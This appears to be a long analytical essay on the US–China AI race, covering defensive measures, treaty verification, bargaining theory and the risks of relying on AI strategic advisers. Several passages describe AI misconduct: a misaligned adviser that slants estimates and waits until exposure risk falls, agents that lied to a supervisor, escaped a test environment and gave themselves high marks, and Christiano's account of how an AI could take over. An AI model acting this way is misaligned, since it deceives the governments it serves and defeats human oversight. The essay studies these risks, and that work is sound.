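Most arguments for racing assume that a big enough lead in AI would be decisive. Buterin (2025) disputes this in *My response to AI 2027*. He says Kokotajlo and colleagues let the leading AI gain almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay where they are today, even though people in the same scenario can cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

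Buterin starts with defences against biological weapons, because the race ending of *AI 2027* finishes with them. He wants cleaner indoor air, through filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light, and constant background testing so that people learn within hours that they are infected. He also wants monitoring that can detect previously unseen viruses, and ways to strengthen the immune system in general. He guesses that cleaner air would cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, early warning threefold, and a stronger immune response 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these would cut the spread 18-fold, and he gives a range of 10 to 20.

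He says this would stop even measles. In a population without immunity, each person with measles infects about 15 others. Dividing that by 18 gives 0.8, and an outbreak dies out when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. But dividing by 10, the low end of his range, gives 1.5, so measles would keep spreading.

Buterin expects defenders to win in cybersecurity eventually. An attacker who alone has a superhuman bug-finder will find plenty of bugs, but once everyone has one, software companies can use it to find the flaws in their code before release. He accepts that he is more optimistic than most experts. Against AI that manipulates people, he proposes less centralised media and personal AIs that run on their owners' devices and warn them about tricks. He thinks politicians and officials should get these AIs first, because they make the most important decisions in a short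 crisis.

These defences can deter an attack without being perfect. Suppose a powerful AI, or a government, values a successful attack at 1, a failed one at 0 and waiting at 0.6. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 60%. Defences that reduce that chance from 90% to 50% are enough to deter it, even though an attack would still have an even chance of succeeding.

The prime minister could order all of this tomorrow without her rival's consent or foreign inspectors. Air filters would be useful against ordinary flu even if the AI danger never came. Like any good defence in a trust dilemma, these measures would also let her hold back with less confidence in her rival. Buterin calls this approach "armor the sheep" and prefers it to hunting down every wolf, because that would take a single power watching everybody, and a hostile AI could take over its machinery.

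Some defences can still alarm a rival, especially tighter security around a country's own AI laboratories. Protecting hospitals, water systems and the air in schools is a safer way to start.

Buterin wants a treaty as well as stronger defences. He thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and that a treaty on the most advanced hardware is the least intrusive way to slow it down. Secure chips would help with both defence and the treaty, since inspectors need hardware they can trust. He worries most about armed forces, which he expects to demand an exemption.

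His argument also depends on the defenders' AI not being too far behind the attacker's, a condition that a racing government would find awkward. He thinks defence fails if one country or company pulls far ahead, so he wants AI to spread widely. That could also put dangerous tools in more hands.

### Is attack easier than defence?

In computer security, evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that attackers have the advantage for now. According to the 80,000 Hours interview, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they broke out of their test environment using zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to the software's makers. A year earlier, TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a report that had circulated in the White House. The report warned that fairly inexpensive attacks could disable leading AI data centres for months and that spies could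 steal the models inside. It added that the most advanced sites under construction probably had the same weaknesses.

Buterin predicted a period like this, in which attackers find more bugs than defenders can fix, so these cases don't refute him. But they don't show how long the period will last. Until it ends, the prime minister can't count on keeping any lead she wins. She also has less reason to fear a deal she can't enforce, since the rival's data centres are probably just as vulnerable.

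Defence looks harder in biology. Kokotajlo thinks governments can manage most misuse of AI by weak groups, but biological weapons may be an exception because attackers may have the advantage. Scher and colleagues add that users can still get round AI models' safeguards fairly easily, so a government can't rely on AI companies to keep dangerous knowledge from terrorists. This is an argument for Buterin's approach, which protects people whatever the attacker knows.

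Buterin's measures would require a lot of building. A software company can send out a fix overnight, but refitting every school, office and bus would take much longer. Suppose the measures make infection 18 times less likely wherever people install them and do nothing anywhere else. A disease that would otherwise spread from each person to three others dies out once the measures cover about 71% of the contacts between people. They would have to cover 99% to stop a disease as contagious as measles, and someone designing a biological weapon can choose one that contagious.

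Buterin himself says a full biological war fought with AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. His measures don't cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). For now, his case gives people a better reason to start building defences early than to stop worrying about who leads the AI race.

### Who gives up the lead?

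An agreement that enforces a tie suits the country that is behind. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up America's lead, so an adviser to the leading country has to ask what that country would get in return.

For the prime minister who thinks a rival's victory would be worth nothing, racing is worth 0.56. She would do better with a tie that carries a 10% risk of catastrophe only if she thinks a tie is worth at least 62% as much as victory. Her rival, for whom racing is worth 0.14, would accept a tie worth 16% as much as victory. The prime minister, who leads the race, is therefore much harder to persuade, and she may hold out for better terms, a problem that bargaining theory studies.

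Supporters of a deal can reply that a tie in which both countries stay rich, free and in charge of their own affairs is worth far more than 62% of world domination, at least to a leader who never wanted to dominate the world. Her lead may also improve her chances less than she thinks. If it gave her a 60% chance of winning instead of 80%, a tie would have to be worth only 47% as much as victory.

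Signing an agreement wouldn't end the quarrel. Alexander calculates that if America's economy then grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase ninefold in ten years, and America could crush China without cheating on AI. Under Plan A, the countries therefore also limit AI-driven industry to special zones that everyone can monitor, and they cap its growth. The negotiators would then have a second, larger treaty to agree on, because they would have to settle how many robots each country may build.

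### Hidden projects

Alexander assumes that China, or America, will hide as many chips as it can, which he estimates at about 1.5% of its total. He reports his colleagues' estimate that a secret project of that size would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

The estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given AI every year, then after six years the hidden 1.5% could do what the whole stock can do today. Open research would also help the cheats, because they could read everything honest researchers published. That is a serious drawback of the AI Futures Project's approach, and slowing the improvement of algorithms would only partly reduce it.

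The team estimates a less than 10% chance that a secret project in the scenario would both stay hidden and win, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worth it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China doesn't need to win. It could sign, cheat a little and eventually leave, and it would still have slowed America down. In the terms used earlier, getting caught might be worth 0.6 to China rather than 0.3, so inspectors would need to catch two cheats out of three.

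The team could reply that destroying the new data centres would make the penalty for getting caught much heavier, and that slowing America would also slow China, which would have less to copy. The reader restates Plan A as America giving up part of its lead to gain several years of safety research, knowing that China will cheat on a small scale. A government that took loss of control seriously might still consider that exchange worthwhile.

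Countries outside the agreement could also undermine it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China paused together without making other countries stop, the next country would probably catch up with them within a couple of years. They expect most states to join a coalition led by both superpowers, and they propose sanctions on those that refuse.

### What Washington and Beijing would accept

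Many readers of Plan A think neither government would ever sign it. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. One critic Mowshowitz quotes can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially if they learn that the United States picked Canada because it is easy to attack. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their own agreement doesn't exist yet.

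Alexander's answer comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that real political change happens in a crisis, when people turn to whatever plan is ready. This is a fair reason to write a treaty early, but an adviser would still need to know how likely such a crisis is and whether it would come in time to warn of the danger. People who don't expect superintelligence soon also have no reason to take on the burden of these measures, as Mowshowitz agrees.

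Neither Trump nor Xi wanted Amodei's slowdown, but after they met in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two sides planned a further exchange by November. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it wouldn't let either government count the other's chips or see what its data centres are doing.

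Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One rule he proposes would make AI companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. Congress could pass it without letting Chinese inspectors into the country, and American regulators could later use their enforcement equipment to show China that the companies were obeying.

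## Whose goals the adviser serves, and whether a government could tell

Aschenbrenner wanted America to reach superintelligence first, Amodei wants a slower race that America still leads, and Kokotajlo's team wants a verified slowdown. They disagree about many facts, including the size of the American lead and the chance of losing control of AI. But even an adviser that knew all the facts could side with any of the three, depending on what its client wanted.

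### The same odds, three clients

Suppose the adviser gives these odds for each course of action. They are purely illustrative, and everyone accepts them.

| | Own dominance | Rival dominance | Shared power | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-out race | 50% | 10% | 5% | 35% |
| Limited race | 40% | 20% | 15% | 25% |
| Agreement | 5% | 10% | 70% | 15% |

Three clients ask what to do. The hawk cares mostly about coming out on top. The cautious hawk wants that too, but dreads losing control of AI. The impartial client, perhaps a body that represents both countries, mostly wants power to stay shared. They score the outcomes like this:

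| | Own dominance | Rival dominance | Shared power | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Cautious hawk | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Impartial client | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

The adviser multiplies each score by the chance of that outcome and adds up the results:

| | All-out race | Limited race | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0.50 + 0 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.52 | 0.40 + 0 + 0.06 + 0 = 0.46 | 0.05 + 0 + 0.28 + 0 = 0.33 |
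| Cautious hawk | 0.50 + 0.02 + 0.025 − 0.175 = 0.37 | 0.40 + 0.04 + 0.075 − 0.125 = 0.39 | 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.35 − 0.075 = 0.345 |
| Impartial client | 0.30 + 0.04 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.39 | 0.24 + 0.08 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.47 | 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.70 + 0 = 0.77 |

An honest adviser would tell the hawk to race, the cautious hawk to run a limited race, and the impartial client to sign an agreement.

The impartial client can be fairly sure of its answer. A limited race would match an agreement only if 30 percentage points in the agreement row moved from shared power to loss of control. The cautious hawk's answer is much more fragile. If loss of control in the all-out race row fell from 35% to 33% and her own dominance rose from 50% to 52%, an all-out race would be worth 0.40 and become her best choice. She cannot know whether 35% or 33% is the better estimate.

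Her best choice also depends on how bad she thinks losing control would be. If her other scores stay the same, she should race all-out if she scores loss of control above −0.3, run a limited race if she scores it between −0.3 and −0.95, and sign an agreement if she scores it lower still. At −0.95, she considers losing control about as bad as dominance is good. Few prime ministers will have chosen a score before they ask for advice, and the adviser's description of what losing control would be like may well determine the one they choose.

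The adviser may serve someone other than the prime minister. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that the leaders of an institution could make its AI systems loyal to them personally, and that AI could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Many governments will also rely on foreign systems. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reports that British officials already use language models to summarise ministers' briefings and write speeches. Those models come from the United States and China, so a British minister who asked one about the AI race would be consulting a product of one of the competitors.

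### What a misaligned adviser would recommend

A misaligned adviser would score the outcomes by its own goals. Suppose it wants only for AI systems to end up in charge and doesn't mind which ones, so it scores loss of control at 1 and everything else at 0. An all-out race is then worth 0.35 to it, a limited race 0.25 and an agreement 0.15, so it will want the prime minister to race. Racing would also help it before anybody wins, because a government in a hurry is likely to give its AI more computing power, more access and fewer inspections. In AI 2027, Agent-5 gained its freedom this way.

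The adviser's preference would change if the two governments planned to let AI systems design the enforcement of an agreement. Both countries would then depend on software they couldn't fully check, and whoever designed it could leave a backdoor. If that raised the chance of loss of control under an agreement from 15% to 40%, the adviser would argue for peace.

A misaligned adviser might also wait before slanting its advice. The honest advice for the cautious hawk is a limited race, which gives the adviser a 25% chance of getting what it wants. Pushing her into an all-out race would raise that to 35%, but somebody might notice the slant and replace the adviser. If the chance of exposure is *c*, pushing gives the adviser a 0.35(1 − *c*) chance, which falls below 25% once *c* passes about 29%. Above that, it does better by behaving exactly like a loyal adviser, possibly for years, until a decision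 comes along where a slant would gain it more or be harder to spot.

A government can therefore learn little about an adviser's motives from what it recommends. Suppose the prime minister thinks there is a 20% chance that her adviser is misaligned, and expects a misaligned adviser to recommend racing 60% of the time and an honest one 40%. Her suspicion should rise to 27% if her adviser recommends racing and fall to 14% if it recommends anything else. A misaligned adviser that knows she thinks this way can earn trust by recommending restraint when the stakes are low. It can also recommend racing as often as an honest adviser would, in which case her suspicion should stay at 20% whatever it recommends.

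People usually judge human advisers by who pays them, which a client can find out, and by the reputations they have to lose. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI, lists the lack of reputational concerns among the reasons AI might persuade people better than humans do. An AI's maker has a reputation to lose, but the maker may know no more than the client about the AI's goals.

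A client may also look for the wrong warning signs. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people wrongly imagine AI persuasion as a salesman's pitch. According to the post, believing the AI will be in the client's interest, and the danger is that she won't notice when something is wrong, or won't look into it if she does. For example, a prime minister whose adviser has been right about the economy, an epidemic and two elections has good reason to trust its advice on China too.

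Outsiders could also corrupt an honest adviser. The computer security expert Bruce Schneier told a panel covered in the Harvard Gazette's *Worried about how AI may affect foreign policy?* (2026) that any AI that makes recommendations to a government will be hacked, and that Russia already tries to manipulate the data that AI systems learn from. A rival might gain more by making the prime minister's adviser a little too cautious than by stealing her engineers' work.

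### Flattery and a bias toward AI

Nobody has shown that today's models have long-term plans for governments, but they do have faults, such as flattery, that would distort advice about a race. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training makes highly rated ones more likely. People tend to like hearing that they are right, so this training can encourage flattery. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton says in Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) that a system that produces answers humans like does not necessarily pursue the goals its makers intended. Schneier also complains that AI systems are overconfident and obsequious, but he blames the companies' choices and thinks they could build systems without these faults.

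A flattering adviser can do harm without lying outright. If it has learned that the cautious hawk would love to win, it only has to report the risk of an all-out race as 33% instead of 35%, and she ends up in a more dangerous race than she would have chosen. It need not have any goal beyond pleasing her.

Models also seem to overrate AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models 100 questions about investments, studies, careers and start-ups, requesting five recommendations for each. None of the questions mentioned AI, but it appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every study and start-up list, but in only 41% of the investment lists.

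That might have been good advice, since nobody knows how often AI should appear in such lists. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore also asked the models for figures they could check. Using official American records, they compared AI jobs with similar jobs in the same occupation, state and industry. The models overestimated the salaries of AI jobs by 11% and those of the other jobs by 3.5%. In another test, they swapped only the job titles. An AI title raised the estimated salary by about 10%, although the AI jobs in that test paid only 2.7% more.

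The researchers then asked the models how many degrees and certificates various university programmes had awarded. The models overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by 28% more than for similar computing programmes. All 11 models' estimates were skewed toward AI in both the salary and degree tests.

Nobody has tested whether this bias extends to military power, so models may not exaggerate the value of winning an AI race. If they do, even a modest exaggeration could matter. The cautious hawk would switch from a limited race to an all-out one if her adviser persuaded her that dominance was worth more than 1.2 rather than 1. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several causes of the bias, including enthusiastic coverage of AI in the training data and training that favours ambitious or agreeable answers. A leader who already believes that AI decides everything would be exposed to both the bias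 towards AI and the tendency to agree.

### How persuasive AI already is

Ministers can reject an adviser's recommendation, and many will hear their own staff argue against it, but an AI now has a considerable advantage in a debate with a human. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with an AI or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions, who had picked the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than that.

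The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. These debaters still lost by about four points. They wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the coached debaters drew level with it.

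The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it makes. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed-down version. Accuracy mattered much less. People could hardly tell who was misleading them, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied.

None of this shows that AI can persuade an expert, because the experts were doing the persuading, and the people they tried to persuade were paid volunteers in online surveys. AI's lead over humans was a little smaller among volunteers who knew more about the issue, 5.4 points instead of 7. Only about 2 of the effect's 13 points remained five to ten months later.

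A national security adviser would be harder to persuade, and might be defending a position she had held for 20 years. But she would be talking to the AI every day, so the effect would have less time to fade. The trial of causal-inference practitioners described earlier is closer to her situation, because the AI did influence specialists in their own field. Together, the two studies suggest that a prime minister should worry if her AI recommends racing, her foreign minister recommends talks, and she decides by asking who argued better.

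### When agents overstep

In 2026 some AI agents deceived the humans who were supposed to supervise them. Field describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a human software maintainer was blocking a Claude agent's task. The agent lied about what it had done and invented a supporter to make its request look reasonable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also went far beyond what anyone had asked.

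These agents were doing technical tasks and did not give political advice. As far as anyone knows, they were trying to complete the task or get a good mark, which is very different from trying to run a country. Investigators could reconstruct what had happened from the messages, files and damaged website the agents left, but an adviser that skewed an estimate by two points would leave no such evidence. Still, the cases make it harder to believe that a model will stay honest with its supervisors when honesty gets in the way of its task.

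### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026, Paul Christiano treated these incidents as a warning of something much worse. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, later ran safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the published version of the lectures, Christiano and Wiblin argue that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Punishing a model for cheating sometimes just teaches it to cheat more cleverly.

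For an adviser, the high score might be the client's approval or a good result on whatever test the government uses to judge its advice. The adviser could earn that score by giving good advice, flattering the client, or influencing the people who judge it.

Christiano's main example is the Hugging Face attack. By his account, as reported in El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), the agents had found that cheating was the quickest way to finish their tasks. They realised that evaluators would penalise cheating and looked for information on how OpenAI was grading them. Within a week they had in effect taken over part of OpenAI's systems and were giving themselves high marks. Christiano thinks a takeover attempt would follow almost the same course, and that the agents in July mainly lacked the ambition to take over completely and did not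 yet treat humans as obstacles.

He said that a more capable system that did see humans as obstacles would prefer them distracted and their sources of information unreliable. A race between two hostile governments would cause much of that distraction and unreliability even if the AI did nothing to encourage it.

His second lecture was about how such a system might win. It could recruit human allies or "play off humans with conflicting goals", he says in Gibbs's *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026). If a government then tried to shut it down, the AI could make it hard for the public to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. Two governments that already suspect each other would be easy to play off, because each would readily believe the other was behind whatever had gone wrong.

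Christiano believes that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would carry about a 50% chance of an AI takeover. He hopes the real figure is much lower, because he doesn't expect developers to go that fast, and he calls any such number a subjective opinion. His estimates have risen quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. In a podcast two months later, he said the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. The estimates may rest on slightly different assumptions, but a government comparing its adviser's 35% with a leading human expert's estimate would find that the expert's estimate changes too.

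Zvi Mowshowitz shares most of Christiano's worries. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he suggests that many people will doubt that an incident like the one at Hugging Face could grow beyond humans' ability to recover. He also lists possible milder endings, in which the AI gets its reward and loses interest or humans notice in time. These are good reasons to question Christiano's estimate of the odds of a takeover, but they are less reassuring about advice, because an adviser that has only learned to seek approval can mislead a government without wanting to overthrow anyone.

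Christiano himself advises slowing down immediately, until companies and governments are able to slow down later. He wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, according to the summary in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence midway through its development, and the American companies could no longer stop even if they saw their models going wrong. A prime minister who followed his advice would start by improving security, whichever of the three recommendations she meant to adopt.

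### Forecasting records

A government might try to judge its adviser by its forecasting record. It could ask for thousands of forecasts about elections, prices and troop movements, then check whether events the adviser gave a 35% chance happened about 35% of the time. *AI tools for strategic awareness*, from the research organisation Forethought, sketches similar tools, including one that would give anybody forecasts as good as those of the best human forecasters. A forecasting record is good protection against an adviser that is overconfident or tells its client what they hope to hear, since either fault would make its forecasts match outcomes less well.

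It measures skill, though, and a misaligned adviser may be very skilled. Such an adviser could forecast honestly for years, then distort one estimate when it mattered. A government would have to watch about 2,300 similar races to distinguish a two-point error in a 35% estimate from chance. There will be only one race, and if it goes badly, there may be nobody left to check the estimate. People also couldn't see what would have happened if the prime minister had chosen differently.

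A government could instead promise to have a later, more trusted AI grade today's strategic advice, and have other forecasters predict the grade. That would give results sooner, but it works only if the later AI is trustworthy, and the adviser being graded may have helped build that AI.

An adviser's good record could also make leaders lazy. A reader of Forethought's article who has worked in scenario planning warns that much of the benefit of such planning comes from people meeting to think about the future. If a machine does this for them, they may lose the skill and see only the options it gives them. In the AI 2027 scenario, Safer-3 lists three options but leaves out a limited race, and an adviser can omit an option like this without making a false forecast.

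### Rival advisers

Courts let two lawyers argue opposite sides because each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The prime minister could likewise have one AI argue for racing and another for an agreement. This should work well if pointing out a flaw in an argument is easier than hiding one.

It also needs a judge who can recognise the flaw. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were about as impressed by false claims as by true ones, so the judge may end up rewarding whichever adviser makes more claims. She can remove that advantage by limiting both advisers to the same short length and giving her staff a week to check every claim. This is probably the cheapest improvement a government could make today. It would help less against a superhuman adviser, because a page of 12 well-chosen, true claims can still mislead by what it leaves out.

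The rivals may also share a fault. If each of three advisers has a 20% chance of being slanted, and the causes are unrelated, the chance that all three are slanted is less than 1%. But if half of each adviser's risk comes from a shared cause, such as similar training data, that chance rises to about 10%. Trabelsi and colleagues tested 11 models from competing companies in the United States, China and France, and all of them leaned the same way.

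Rival superhuman advisers might make a bargain, as the American and Chinese AIs do in AI 2027. The prime minister would see them argue fiercely, make many concessions and settle on a recommendation that suited them both. She could ask a third AI to watch for collusion, but she would then have to trust that AI. Christiano expects that people will soon rely on AI to review other AI, because much of AI development will become extremely hard for humans to follow. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* notes that this has its own risks.

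### Neutral wording

Some of the bias in an adviser's answer comes from the question. Trabelsi and colleagues asked only for the "top", "best" or "most promising" current options, and they cite other research finding that such wording makes models recommend AI more often. "How do we win the AI race?" has the same defect, because it assumes there is a race and that the client wants to win it.

A careful official would ask the adviser what each course of action would probably lead to. She could also borrow the researchers' title-swapping method and describe the situation twice, swapping only the two countries' names. If the adviser tells the leading country to race when it is called America and to negotiate when it is called China, the name is affecting the advice. To test for flattery, one official could say that she favours racing and another that she favours a deal. The adviser should give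 both the same odds for each outcome.

These tests suit present models, which often respond to the wording without noticing why. The tests can fail once the model knows who is asking. Philenews' *Πώς η AI γίνεται εργαλείο πολιτικής προπαγάνδας* describes an experiment by the security company CrowdStrike, whose researchers asked a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to write computer code. When they posed as users connected with groups that Beijing considers sensitive, such as Uyghurs and Tibetans, the model's code contained far more errors and security flaws than it did for other users with identical requests. The result doesn't prove that anybody intended this, but it shows that a model can give worse help to particular people.

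A superhuman adviser would hardly need to be told who its client was, because the details of the situation would identify it. Only one country would be eight months ahead of its main rival, with a particular set of laboratories and a particular election coming up. Removing these details would hide the client but also make the advice useless. The adviser may also recognise that it is being tested. Christiano says that AI systems can already tell when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

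### A shared adviser

The two governments might consult the same AI. Both could inspect it beforehand, and both would hear the same answer at the same time, so it couldn't alarm each of them with different claims about the other. This could be very useful in a trust dilemma, because a government that knows its rival has received the same estimates and advice has more reason to expect that rival to hold back.

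An adviser shared by two countries will have difficulty serving both if their goals conflict. Suppose both countries are hawks and the first is ahead, with the odds in the table at the start of this section. One country's dominance is the other's defeat, so an all-out race by the leader is worth only 0.12 to the country behind, a limited race 0.26 and an agreement 0.38. The leader's best choice is still an all-out race. If the adviser adds the two countries' totals together, it gets 0.64 for an all-out race, 0.72 for a limited race and 0.71 for an agreement. It would narrowly recommend a limited race, and the leader would expect to do better by ignoring it. Two impartial governments would get a clear recommendation to sign an agreement, but they would probably have reached one without help.

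A shared adviser would also need a builder that both governments trust. Schneier expects governments to make their own AI for sensitive negotiations, and cites a public Swiss model as a forerunner, but if a prime minister trusts a system because her own engineers built it, her rival will suspect it for the same reason. Both sides' intelligence services would have a strong reason to tamper with a neutral system. If the shared adviser were misaligned, neither side would have an independent adviser to contradict it. AI 2027 ends badly in this way, with a jointly designed AI that both governments trust.

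### Reading the adviser's reasoning

These checks all judge the adviser by what it tells people, but a government could also look at how it reaches its conclusions. According to slides by the researcher Owain Evans from an earlier series of Hinton Lectures, many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and humans can still spot bad intentions in it. Evans says training can make them harder to spot. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to hide its intentions, as children learn to lie. If they reward only its answers, its reasoning may drift into a dialect that nobody can read. Some researchers are also developing models that reason without words, because this may work better.

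A government that buys an adviser could insist on readable reasoning and accept a less capable system as a result. Insisting would be harder during a race, when the rival's adviser might be reasoning faster in a form that nobody could read. Even readable reasoning could be too long to follow if it ran to a million pages. Patel reports that Christiano gives no single current method better than even odds of letting humans control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution as they become superintelligent, but people would then have to decide whether to believe them.

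The prime minister could refuse to consult an AI, but not using these systems also carries risks when other countries do, as Christiano pointed out in a lecture covered by BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). She could instead ask mainly for things that humans can check once the adviser has pointed them out, such as the site of a hidden data centre, a loophole in a draft treaty or a weakness in the water supply. A misaligned adviser could still choose which loopholes to mention, but each one it did mention would be worth closing, whatever its motive.

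## Whether better strategic reasoning makes agreement easier

Political scientists have studied for decades why rivals fail to reach deals, and poor reasoning explains only some of the failures. Two rival leaders might therefore fail to agree even if each had an honest, loyal adviser that could out-negotiate any diplomat and knew that an all-out race may end in disaster. People who hope that wiser machines will end the AI race expect such advisers to find the deal that humans keep missing.

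### Why a deal should exist

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war causes losses on both sides. If two states can roughly foresee how a war would end, they do better to agree to a similar settlement beforehand and avoid those losses.

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 15. War is then worth 60 − 15 = 45 to A and 40 − 15 = 25 to B, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives A between 45 and 75. In general, if A wins with probability *p*, and war costs A a fraction *a* of the prize and B a fraction *b*, both prefer peace to war whenever A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The width of that range is the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

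An AI race wastes value much as a war does, because it carries risks of war and loss of control that an agreement could reduce.

Fearon assumes that there is some true probability of victory, that the two sides can divide the prize as they like, and that neither enjoys gambling. The hawk from the previous section violates the last assumption. She scored dominance at 1 and shared power at 0.4, so she would rather toss a coin for everything, which is worth 0.5 to her, than accept half. An adviser's better reasoning can't correct this, because it is a preference rather than a mistake. But a 30% risk of losing control would cut the value of the coin toss to 0.35, and she would then prefer half.

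### Secrets and bluffs

Rivals may miss a deal because they disagree about who would win. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and racing would cost each side 15. A thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, so it wants at least 45 from a deal. B puts its own chance at 75%, so it wants at least 60, and no division of 100 gives them both enough. If B's adviser persuades it that its chance is only 65%, B will accept 50 and a deal becomes possible. With these costs, some split satisfies both sides as long as their estimates add up to no more than 130%.

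Fearon traces such disagreements to patriotic overconfidence, analysts who draw different conclusions from the same complicated evidence, and secrets. Good advisers should reduce the first two, at least if leaders listen to them. This may be the best reason to expect smarter advice to make agreement easier.

Secrets are harder to deal with, as Russia and Japan found before their war of 1904. Japan had reformed its army and had excellent intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the Far East. The Tsar and his advisers thought Japan wouldn't dare attack and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Most historians of the war think Japan would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan couldn't explain how it planned to win without risking the plan.

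A government with a superhuman hacking system would have the same difficulty. It could prove its strength by naming the flaw that would let it shut down its rival's data centres, but the rival would then fix the flaw.

Each side gets a better deal by looking stronger than it is. A loyal superhuman adviser would presumably help its side both to bluff and to see through the other side's bluffs, but nobody knows which skill would improve faster.

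### A rival that will soon be stronger

Two states that know everything about each other can still go to war. Suppose state A's AI is improving quickly, so A's chance of winning a war will rise from 60% to 90% next year. The states are dividing a prize worth 100, and only 10 of it is available before then.

Fighting now is worth 25 to B. If B waits, A can give it at most the whole 10 this year. Next year 90 will remain, but fighting for it would be worth 90 × 10% − 15 = −6 to B, so B will have no reason to resist if A takes everything. Waiting is therefore worth at most 10, so B attacks now.

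A would be willing to promise B 30 of the prize permanently, since A would then keep 70 instead of the 45 it gets from war. But B knows that A could break the promise next year without fearing the consequences. This is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot make a believable promise because it will later gain by breaking it. Fearon argues that this problem makes preventive war rational, and that a shift in power alone would not make it so.

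Better advice could make an attack more likely here. Human leaders in B might not notice how fast A was rising until it was too late to attack, but a superintelligent adviser would warn them while they still could.

A's adviser could avert the war by recommending that A limit its own rise. If A's chance next year were only two thirds, B could expect 90 × ⅓ − 15 = 15 from a later settlement. With the 10 that A concedes now, B would get 25, the same as from fighting. A could keep up to 75, so it gains by giving up some of its future strength. An adviser to the leading country might see this even if its generals did not. But B must be able to check that the limit is real, so the two sides would again need inspections.

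A similar problem arises when attacking first is a big advantage. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a shoot-out, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A's chance of winning is 80% if it strikes first and 45% if B does, and war costs each side 15. A surprise attack is then worth 65 to A and 40 to B, so no split of 100 can give both sides as much as they expect from attacking. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often this large, and thinks it mostly makes war more likely by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept. AI that could disable an opponent's defences overnight might create an advantage large enough to rule out any deal.

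The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant, mainly because of commitment problems.

Fearon is much less worried about the trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to. He thinks two states could easily solve it by talking. If he is right, superhuman advisers would be best at solving a problem that ordinary diplomats can already handle.

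### Stakes that nobody can divide

World domination looks indivisible, since only one side can have it. Fearon accepts that indivisible stakes could cause a war in theory, but he doubts that many stakes are really indivisible. States can pay each other, link one dispute to another, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. A superintelligent adviser should be better than any human at inventing such arrangements.

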